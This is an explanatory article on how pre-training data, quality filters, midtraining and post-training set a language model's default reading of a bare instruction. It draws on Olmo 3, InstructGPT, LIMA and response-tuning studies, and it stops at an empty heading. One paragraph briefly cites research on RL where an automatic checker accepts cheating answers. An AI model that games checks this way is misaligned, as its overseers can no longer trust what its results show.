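# How pre-training and post-training together set a language model's default reading of instructions

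## What it means for a model to have a default reading

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text produces a continuation. Chat assistants are language models with several further rounds of training, and much of what people type into them is short and leaves a lot unsaid.

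*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" to illustrate what a model has to learn before it can serve as an assistant. An assistant should treat the prompt as an instruction to carry out, so "Give me a recipe for cake" is the wrong continuation. As text alone, though, the prompt does not determine what comes next. It could come from a list of sample requests, in which case the request for cake is a perfectly good continuation. It could be a post on a cooking forum, followed by someone's reply, perhaps a question about raw eggs. Or a recipe could follow at once.

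A model's default reading of an instruction is the one its responses most often fit when nothing in the context indicates which reading the writer means. To measure it, a researcher samples many responses to the same prompt and counts how many fit each reading. A default can be strong (95 responses in 100) or weak (40 in 100, with the rest scattered across other readings). Hewitt and colleagues instead take the most probable token at every step, which, as they note, exposes only the locally most likely choices. With this method, a reading with a 30 per cent share might never appear.

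A model's reading of an instruction has three parts: what kind of text it is in (such as a list, a forum thread or a conversation with an assistant), who is speaking to whom, and which task or sense the writer has in mind. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, might want a full method with quantities or a link to one, and the classic version or a quick one. A model can get the task right and the speaker wrong, as when it writes a forum reply that contains a complete recipe but comes from a hobby cook instead of an assistant.

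### The training stages

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes its objective as a sum over all positions t in a document of

log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

which training makes as large as possible. The sum grows whenever the model puts more probability on the token that actually came next. No term in it refers to instructions, users or helpfulness. A request followed by another request is as valid a training example as a request followed by an answer.

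Midtraining keeps this objective but changes the text. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion more to lengthen the context the model can handle. The midtraining mix included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) reports about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining for the team's largest model, including records of AI agents at work, laid out in the model's own chat format. So a "base model", the product of these document stages, may have trained on a lot of text besides web pages. If it answers a bare instruction, it did not necessarily learn to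 do so from the web.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same log-probability score to example prompts paired with the responses developers want, but counts only the response tokens. Developers usually wrap each example in markers that label the user's and assistant's turns, so the format partly indicates who is speaking to whom. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as drawing out and formatting abilities more than teaching new ones. This common view is plausible for small datasets, but harder to hold for the largest K2-Horizon model, whose SFT ran to 330 billion tokens, over three times the size of Olmo 3's whole midtraining mix.

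Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and the model learns from the difference between them. Some developers first fit a reward model, which predicts the better response, and then train the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model directly on the pairs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse ones from a model about fifty times smaller. When they trained a development model only to imitate the better responses, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

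In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. For instruction following in Olmo 3, the score is 1 if a response meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise.

Textbooks give the order as SFT, preference training, then RL, but practice varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RL for reasoning famous, was trained with SFT, RL, SFT, and RL again, with each stage supplying material for the next. The K2 Team began with RL on five copies of their largest model, merged the copies, and did SFT last.

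### Readings as a weighted mixture

A simple formula connects the proportions of readings to the probabilities of responses. Write x for the prompt, y for a response and z for a reading. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all readings z.

The first factor is the weight of a reading given the prompt, and the second is the probability of the response under that reading. The formula comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, where z is a hidden "concept" behind a document and the sum is an integral. They wanted to explain why a model that sees "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" continues with "Polish". They argue that pre-training documents have a consistent hidden theme, such as the conventions of a short biography, and that a model must infer the theme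 from the words so far to predict such documents well.

By Bayes' rule, the weight p(z | x) is proportional to p(z) · p(x | z), where p(z) is how common the kind of text z is and p(x | z) is how well it accounts for the prompt x. In the setting of Xie and colleagues, each added example supplies more evidence, and they prove that with enough examples the right concept gets all the weight, provided it is distinct enough from the alternatives. A bare instruction supplies little evidence because it is one short string that several readings account for about equally well, so the prior p(z) largely determines the default reading.

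This account is idealised. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that documents come from hidden Markov models (simple generators that step through unseen states), and that the training data includes the right concept. In their own experiments on a small synthetic dataset, larger models learned better from examples even when their pre-training loss was the same, which the theory does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to practical large models, but no one has a list of the readings in a web-scale corpus. It is safest to treat z as a label for sorting outputs, without assuming that any component of the network corresponds to it.

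### What a reward does to the mixture

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts with the case where developers train a model only to maximize the reward for its responses. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse.

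The usual remedy is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model is the average, over the tuned model's own responses, of log(tuned probability / base probability). Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best solution has an exact form:

tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

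Here r is the reward, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To prove that the formula is the best solution, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) solves it for r and substitutes the result into the objective. The base-model terms cancel, leaving a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the claimed solution. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the claimed solution maximizes the objective.

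Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) later restated the result as an "exponential tilt" of the base model in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They note that in practice a single reward usually combines several properties, some of which merely happen to accompany what people preferred. If annotators like thorough answers, the tilt may also favour length. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading has gaps. For instance, it does not explain why average reward in RL from human feedback grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

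Together, the two formulas imply that a reading's new weight is its old weight times the average of exp(r/β) over the responses that fit it, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. If all responses under a reading earn the same reward, that average is exp(r/β).

The numbers in this example are invented. A base model treats the tiramisu prompt as an item in a list 70 per cent of the time, as a forum post 25 per cent and as an instruction 5 per cent. The rewards for these readings are 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

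| Reading (invented numbers) | Base model | Reward | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List: another request follows | 70% | 0 | 40.0% | 0.4% |
| Forum post: a reply follows | 25% | 1 | 38.9% | 8.4% |
| Instruction: a recipe follows | 5% | 2 | 21.1% | 91.2% |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, about 2.7 and about 7.4, which turn the starting shares into 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37 before rescaling. At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, about 55 and about 2,981. The rewards are the same in both columns, but another request is still the most common response at β = 1. As β falls, the default changes twice, first to the forum reply at about 0.97 and then to the recipe at about 0.62.

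*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) works out what happens when training rewards only one answer. That answer's log-odds rise by R/β, where R is the reward, and the other answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. If only the recipe reading were rewarded, the list and forum readings would keep their ratio of 70 to 25 however hard the developers trained.

### Rare readings and weak penalties

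A reading with almost no prior probability is hard to reach. If the recipe in the example started at one in a million instead, and the forum reply gained the probability the recipe lost, the same rewards at β = 0.25 would bring the recipe to about 0.02 per cent. A small enough β would still make the recipe likely in theory, but RL learns from responses that the model samples, and a one-in-a-million response may never come up in practice.

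In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The reward was all or nothing, apart from a penalty on length. One model never produced the quotation before or after reinforcement learning. Another rose from about 0.5 to 10 per cent, and a third from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent. Because these were three different models, they differed in more than their starting probabilities. Changing the starting probability within one model gave better evidence. After SFT on the quotation, the model that had been stuck at zero began reinforcement learning at 42.8 per cent and finished at 100.

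Partial credit can reduce the obstacle. When Clay and colleagues gave it for near misses, the model that had stopped at 10 per cent reached nearly 50. On a competition mathematics problem, a right-or-wrong reward took another model from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent, while credit for intermediate steps took it to 92.2. A starting point just under 4 per cent was enough for the quotation but not for the mathematics, so I wouldn't look for a universal threshold. Even with partial credit, a version that the researchers had first trained away from the correct answer stayed at zero.

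Developers can instead raise the prior before the reward stage begins. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to instil odd traits by preference training, but some were absent from the model by default. They first rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the SFT prompts so that they displayed those traits.

A weaker penalty lets post-training override the corpus, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Whether that is desirable depends on what the base model would otherwise contribute. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which the automatic checker accepts some cheating answers as well as correct ones. In one configuration, a stronger penalty cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 because it held the model to the base model's mix of accepted answers, when ordinary training would have reached a better mix.

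Many recent RL recipes have no explicit penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3, citing common practice, and found that this did not destabilise training. With β = 0, the formula implies collapse onto the highest-scoring responses, but real runs stop well before that point, and the starting model still determines which responses get scored. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observed that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change well, but not the exact proportions in a finished model.

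### Why the formula cannot identify causes

It is tempting to read the two factors as a division of credit, with base(y | x) as the corpus's share and exp(r/β) as post-training's. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, show why the formula cannot support this by itself. Take any tuned model and any base model, and define the reward as

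r(x, y) = β · log(tuned(y | x) / base(y | x)).

The formula now holds exactly for any kind of training, as long as neither model gives zero probability to a response that the other can produce. Mitchell and colleagues use this identity to add the change from fine-tuning a model of one size to a base model of another. But the identity gives no evidence about what caused the change. Suppose the right-hand column of the table came from SFT, without any reward. Solving backwards at β = 0.25 would still give "rewards" of about −1.27, −0.27 and 0.73, which are the original 0, 1 and 2 shifted by a constant. The same calculation would work for a model post-trained on chess games.

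The choice of reference model is a second difficulty. In RL the reference is typically the model after SFT, so everything learned in SFT counts as "prior". If the reference is instead the model at the end of pre-training, what was learned in SFT counts as "reward". Neither choice is wrong, but we can't tell from either one whether a reading came from web pages, from instruction data in the midtraining mix or from the fine-tuning examples.

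To find that out, researchers have to change one factor and keep the rest fixed. They can apply the same fine-tuning to models trained on different corpora, or different fine-tuning to the same base model. If they can't do either, they can compare checkpoints from a single training run, which is much easier now that the Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon teams release models from every stage. In the film quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed only the starting probability, and one model's final success rate went from 0 to 100 per cent.

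## A bare instruction given to a base model

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, its service for developers. InstructGPT was GPT-3, a base model from 2020, with post-training added. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change and illustrated it with one prompt: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon". The output shown for GPT-3 was four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

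All four requests start with "Explain" and name a 6-year-old as the audience, and one also keeps the limit of a few sentences. The topics move from a historical event to famous scientific theories. GPT-3's output reflected much of the prompt's structure, but it continued as the same speaker, making four more requests. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different" from doing the task a user wants.

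The continuation fits any document in which one writer lists several requests in a row and any answers come at the end or on another page, such as a worksheet, a page of essay topics or a set of interview questions. The prompt's wording also suggests such a document, because it is a command that sets a length and includes no greeting or reason. A parent on a forum would more likely ask how to explain the moon landing to their child. Length limits are more typical of people who set exercises.

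The list reading also becomes more likely as GPT-3 writes more requests. After the second request, the text is already a list of two, so a third is more likely than the second was. Xie and colleagues described how additional examples concentrate probability on one reading, and here the model's own output supplies the examples. A modest preference at the first token can therefore determine the form of the whole response.

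OpenAI chose this example for a product announcement and printed one completion per model, so it shows that GPT-3 could respond this way, but not how often it did. The company's broader evidence comes from prompts that customers had sent, on which human raters significantly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They still preferred it when researchers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to bring it into an "instruction-following mode". A user who knew how to write such a prefix could presumably avoid some of the unwanted lists, so InstructGPT's advantage must have included more than its reading of the prompt.

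### What web pages contain

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a web corpus each kind of document takes up. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed junk and duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. They used a large language model to sort a sample of the pages into 24 formats, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

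Developers usually score each page of such a corpus with a quality filter and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues also measured which formats remain after two widely used filters are applied. FineWeb-Edu's filter predicts how educational a page is, and DataComp-LM's predicts how closely the page resembles a set of high-quality example documents.

| Format | Before filtering | DataComp-LM filter | FineWeb-Edu filter |
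|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 26.0% | 16.2% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 12.4% | 4.4% |
| Encyclopedic and similar articles | 3.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Pages of frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

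Only the last two formats reliably put a request next to its answer, and they make up just 1.2 per cent of the unfiltered corpus. Most of the requests in them are probably questions rather than commands. Tutorials contain the answer without the request. For example, a recipe page has a title and a method, but no one asking for the recipe. In comment sections and transcripts the speaker changes, but the next speaker may just as easily disagree, make a joke or ask a question in return.

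Worksheets, which would best explain GPT-3's continuation, have no separate category. A page of exercises could count as a tutorial, structured data or a listing, so these figures don't show how common such pages are. The small percentages are also rough. The large model confidently labelled the format of only 79 per cent of pages, and the small classifier's labels matched on 91.8 per cent of those. Labelling errors of that size could easily distort a share of 0.8 per cent, though they are less likely to explain why it tripled under one filter.

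In the Bayesian formula, the weight of a reading depends both on these shares and on how well the reading accounts for the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that question-and-answer pages are ten times as common as worksheets, but that a line like the moon-landing prompt opens one worksheet in 1,000 and one question-and-answer page in 100,000. The worksheet reading then gets ten times the weight of the question-and-answer reading.

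### Filters that favour answers

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public test bed for comparing training corpora. The DataComp-LM filter is a classifier that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half random web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pages.

The positive examples came from two places. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with responses, mostly from conversations with GPT-4. The other was high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. These posts closely resemble the moon-landing request together with its answer.

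GPT-3's developers had used more conventional reference texts for filtering: Wikipedia, books and a collection of web pages. Li and colleagues tried a similar mix on models with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 37.5 on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. The average was 41.0 when they used the instruction data and Reddit posts as positive examples. The corpora behind GPT-3 and many newer models therefore differ in the kind of text their filters select, as well as in size and date.

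This kind of filter adds no instruction data to the corpus. It keeps ordinary web pages, but more of them answer questions and far fewer sell things. It also selects among pages of the same format. To measure how much this selection contributes, Wettig and colleagues trained models on pages drawn at random in the same proportions of topic and format as the filtered corpus. This recovered 84 per cent of the filter's average benchmark gain for FineWeb-Edu but only 35 per cent for DataComp-LM, so most of the DataComp-LM filter's benefit comes from which blogs or forum threads it keeps. Presumably it favours the ones that explain something, although a classifier that uses only word pairs can't assess whether the explanation is any good.

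The formula predicts that a base model trained on the filtered corpus will answer bare instructions more often, but benchmark scores are weak evidence for this. Wettig and colleagues put five worked examples into each benchmark prompt, and worked examples largely determine which reading applies. Li and colleagues examined a related worry, that filtering with instruction data might use up the gains from later instruction tuning, and found that it did not.

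For Olmo 3, a later model, Ettinger and colleagues kept both of these sources of positive examples and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. They also set the number of copies of each page according to its score. In one example they give, they drop the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and include each page in the top 5 per cent seven times.

Without a filter of this kind, a team can still end up with more answers in its corpus by tuning it for benchmarks, even if it gives no thought to instructions. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the predicted mixture tripled the share of question-and-answer forums to 2.4 per cent. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it raised the share of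 tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar search, aimed at raising the probability of correct benchmark answers, to set the proportions of topics and sources in Olmo 3's corpus.

### Instruction data placed in the corpus

Developers have moved data between pre-training and post-training in both directions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning, the model's scores on some academic tasks fell. To counter this, OpenAI kept training on a small fraction of GPT-3's original data, which worked better than a stronger KL penalty. Developers now more often do the reverse, adding instruction data to the stages that train on documents.

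In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models from scratch. They fine-tuned a model to write instruction-response pairs about any text it receives, then ran it on a fifth of the 200 million web texts in their corpus, producing 200 million pairs, or about 10 billion tokens. They compared models trained on the original corpus with models trained on the enriched one for the same number of tokens. The average score on nine benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion. When the researchers instruction-tuned the smaller models, the one trained on the enriched corpus improved faster on MMLU.

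These gains are modest, but the arrangement of the data matters more here than the scores. Each example starts with a text, followed by an instruction, a response, another instruction and another response. The models train on every token, so they learn to write instructions as well as responses. But they see a response after each instruction, whereas a worksheet lists instructions without responses. This is indirect evidence about a bare instruction, because the first instruction in each example follows a text on the same subject.

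The practice spread within the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoE* (2024) reports no consistent gains from adding Reddit posts and FLAN, a large set of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, to pre-training, and leaves this unexplained. A few months later, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a pool of midtraining data that includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN and 1.26 billion tokens of selected questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

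For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept question-answer pairs and chats out of the main pre-training run and used them in midtraining instead. They argued that there was too little of this data to matter among trillions of tokens, and that its strong effect on benchmark scores would have distorted their comparisons of other sources. The table shows each kind of source's share of the tokens and documents in the midtraining mix.

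| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32% | 11% |
| Code | 20% | 12% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% | 15% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% | 54% |
| Reasoning traces | 8% | 1% |
| Instructions with responses | 6% | 7% |

The two columns differ because many of the question-answer items are very short. The largest source consists of 101 million multiple-choice items, averaging about 58 tokens each, which GPT-4o mini wrote from Reddit posts and comments. For a bare instruction, the share of documents may be more informative, because a prompt with nothing before it resembles the opening of a document. More than half of the documents in this mix are short questions with answers, so an answer would be a likely continuation even though web pages and PDFs account for more than twice as many tokens.

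The instruction data consists of FLAN, which makes up 5 per cent of the tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, which makes up another 1.1 per cent. After comparing formats in small training runs, Ettinger and colleagues joined the messages with a blank line instead of the usual turn markers. As a result, about 1.45 million documents in the mix can open with a plain-text request, followed by a blank line and an answer. Someone who types the moon-landing prompt into Olmo 3's base model and adds a blank line reproduces that layout.

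The way requests are formatted in the training data probably affects which prompts a base model reads as an assistant would. A base model that has seen requests mainly inside chat markers, as in K2-Horizon's agent records, may respond differently to the same request when the markers are missing.

The kind of instruction also matters. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT to models trained on FLAN and on T0, a similar collection, on prompts from real customers. OpenAI's explanation was that academic tasks do not represent how people use language models. A base model trained on a lot of FLAN may therefore be more likely to answer a reading-comprehension question than to follow a request to explain the moon landing to a child.

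Ettinger and colleagues report that midtraining improved scores in all the targeted areas, and that the gains remained after supervised fine-tuning. As with the filters, these scores measure ability on benchmarks. A count of how often the base model carries out a bare instruction before and after midtraining would be much more relevant here.

### Chatbot text that arrives with the crawl

Chatbot text also reaches base models because people publish it on the web. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The Common Crawl pages that Li and colleagues used all date from before 2023, and Wettig and colleagues took their corpus from the same pool. The format shares given earlier therefore describe a web with almost no ChatGPT output, and the filter's effect on them is not due to chatbot text in the crawl.

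Olmo 3's web data runs to the end of 2024, when such text was much more common. Its filter was also trained on chatbot conversations, so it probably gives chatbot-written pages high scores, and high-scoring pages can appear in the corpus several times. This is inferred from the design, and the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large.

It isn't clear whether this text makes a base model more likely to read an instruction as a request to be answered. People paste whole conversations into forums and blog posts, where an answer follows each request. But they also publish lists of recommended prompts without answers, which support the continuation that GPT-3 gave in 2022. Some of the text also describes how AI systems behave, which may affect the reading in a different way.

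Some researchers prefer older base models because they are concerned about this contamination. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used OpenAI's davinci-002 for this reason in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic testing and so is free of the contamination that testing caused. They argue that nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. They call davinci-002 only relatively clean, and they base this on its age, not on an inspection of its corpus.

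Their experiment gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the continuations with what the human authors wrote next. For English, they scored each text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative it is. The base models continued the texts. The instruction-tuned models tended to treat them as problems to solve, answering questions in them, summarising them or rating them, so the researchers had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. GPT-3 did the opposite in the moon-landing example, continuing a request as though it were part of a document.

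Davinci-002 came close to human style, especially on a dimension where most of the other models drifted towards spelling out everything they refer to. Milička and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the model had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and it had not trained on the output of earlier language models. The results favour the first reason. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely overall, although it is newer and may well have seen chatbot text. Its instruction-tuned version failed completely on some of the texts. If chatbot text in the training data were the main cause of the drift, the base version should have drifted too.

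That conclusion applies to style after 500 words of context, which is enough to establish what kind of document the model is continuing. A bare instruction provides only about a dozen words. For a prompt like the moon landing one, several readings are plausible and the context does little to separate them. A small amount of chatbot text in the corpus could therefore change which reading the model follows, even if it left the continuation of a memoir unchanged.

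### Choosing a baseline

Recent base models train on more than web text. Olmo 3's base model, for example, has already trained on part of an earlier model's fine-tuning data. If it and its chat version both explain the moon landing when instructed to, that behavior need not come from ordinary web pages. Comparing the two models will therefore tend to attribute some of the effect of instruction data to web text.

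An old base model reduces this problem but creates others. Davinci-002 differs from any current chat model in size and training corpus as well as in its lack of post-training, so any of these could explain a difference between their responses. It is also less useful outside English. When Milička and colleagues repeated their study in Czech, they found no base model that worked properly.

Checkpoints from a single training run give a cleaner comparison. Ettinger and colleagues held their task data back until midtraining, so the Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of the main pre-training run was trained on none of it, apart from whatever was already on the web. The next checkpoint was trained on the full midtraining mix. If the earlier one continues the moon-landing prompt with more requests and the later one explains the landing, midtraining made the difference, though the comparison would not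 show whether the cause was FLAN, the Tülu 3 data or the millions of flashcards. Finding that out would take further runs that each leave out one source.

The quality filter and any chatbot pages in the crawl affect both checkpoints equally, so this comparison can't detect their influence. Researchers would need models whose corpora differ only in the filter or only in the cut-off date. Li and colleagues have trained models that differ only in the filter's positive examples. Repeating that design with bare instructions in place of benchmark questions would show whether filtering alone changes the model's output from a list of requests to an answer.

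## How little training makes a base model follow instructions

Fine-tuning on very little data can make a base model answer requests instead of listing more of them, which would be expensive to achieve by changing the pre-training corpus. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total. They collected 400 of the examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of academic language tasks.

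The training prompts cover many subjects, but the responses are deliberately similar in style. Zhou and colleagues dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, used the first person or mentioned other answers, and they wrote their own responses in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with the commercial chatbots of April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. LIMA did worse in longer conversations, so the researchers added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the base model, which reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

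Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, their word for post-training, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In the mixture formula, post-training would change the weights of the readings, p(z | x), and leave the responses under each reading, p(y | x, z), almost unchanged.

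Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, on hundreds of academic tasks. When they cut the description of each classification task down to a list of the permitted answers, the model scored almost as well as with full descriptions. Training on one example per task seems to have taught it mainly the answer format. The share of permitted answers rose from 27 to 97 per cent. The share of correct answers rose from about 13 to 43 per cent, close to the 42.6 per cent achieved by guessing randomly among the permitted answers.

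### Training on answers alone

In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues introduced response tuning, which keeps the turn markers and the response of an ordinary fine-tuning example but replaces the instruction with an empty string. Ordinary tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of a response given its instruction, while response tuning raises only p(y), the probability of the response on its own. The training data therefore doesn't indicate which request a response belongs to. Hewitt and colleagues wrote that the expected result was "a nonsense model".

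They used the responses from LIMA's 1,030 examples and two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an early relative of Olmo 3. They then compared each response-tuned model with the same base model tuned in the ordinary way on the full examples. For the comparison they used AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses to each of 805 instructions, with a correction for length. A score of 50 per cent would mean the two models were equally good.

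Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the base model. Response-tuned OLMo-7B won 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for its base model. The OLMo result matters because its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pre-training. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of Llama 2.

Hewitt and colleagues checked for other ways the training data might have conveyed information about instructions. The turn markers contained the words "user" and "assistant", which could have suggested a conversation. When the researchers replaced them with the letters A and B, Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8 per cent. Some responses also began by restating the question, which would give the model something like an instruction. The researchers used GPT-4 to find 99 of these and rewrite them to remove the restatement.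 OLMo-7B then had a win rate of 43.3 per cent, almost the same as before.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran the same kind of experiment on four newer models and had people rate the answers. Across three sets of training responses, raters accepted an average of 84 per cent of the answers from a response-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 90 per cent from one with 9 billion.

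### Where the link was learned

If no one taught these models during tuning which answer goes with which instruction, they must have learned it earlier. Hewitt and colleagues propose that a base model already links instructions to their answers, but gives every good answer so little probability that some other response is always more likely.

One test of whether base models already link instructions to their responses used pairs of examples from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses. For each pair, the test checked whether a model, given one instruction, assigned a higher probability to that instruction's response than to the other's. Guessing would be right half the time. The Llama-2-7B base model was right on 80.4 per cent of pairs and its instruction-tuned version on 77.4 per cent. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent, so tuning did not improve this ability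 in either model.

A base model can link an instruction to the right answer and still rarely give that answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, after the tiramisu prompt, the model gives 96 per cent of its probability to further requests, 3.9 per cent to tiramisu recipes and 0.1 per cent to answers that belong to other questions. Training then multiplies the weight of anything that looks like an answer by 100, whatever its subject. After rescaling, tiramisu recipes have about 79 per cent, further requests 19 and stray answers 2. Tiramisu recipes are 39 times as likely as stray answers both before and after training. Real tuning won't raise all answers equally, but the example shows how training on responses alone, p(y), can improve responses to instructions, p(y | x).

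The ranking test, however, is coarse. The wrong response usually concerns a different subject, so a model can pass by ranking a text about tiramisu higher when the instruction mentions tiramisu. A model could learn to do this from almost any web page, including a recipe page with no request in it. A harder test would compare the right response with a bad one on the same subject.

An and colleagues added polite refusals, with reasons, to the training responses but left out the unsafe requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on the full pairs. To do this, a model has to connect a refusal with the kind of request that should get one, which takes more than a shared subject. An and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer threads in the pre-training data could have taught such connections. These threads are a small part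 of the web, as the format counts showed, but trillions of tokens still include many of them.

### Poems, code and chess

Response tuning still shows the model a thousand varied and helpful answers. Hewitt and colleagues next tested whether the model needs such answers. They tuned the same base models on a single narrow task each, such as writing a poem from its title, and ran the same head-to-head comparison with models tuned on LIMA.

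| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code from short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Worked answers to school maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

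When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry model replied in ordinary prose rather than verse. The recipe model began its reply with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. The maths model usually wrote normal responses but ended them with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training data marks final answers. The closer a prompt was to a school maths problem, the more of the maths style appeared.

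Tuning on one task made the model answer nearly all prompts instead of continuing them, but the task's style appeared mostly on prompts like those in training. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a developer who tunes a model for one job may have made a general assistant by accident, and should test it as one.

The chess model was the exception, replying to almost every instruction with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games start with one of a few standard moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn and repeat. Chess also differs from the other tasks in that its prompts are pairs of ratings, which contain no request, and its outputs contain no sentences. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes, but it does show that not all fine-tuning produces an assistant.

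### Three rules written by hand

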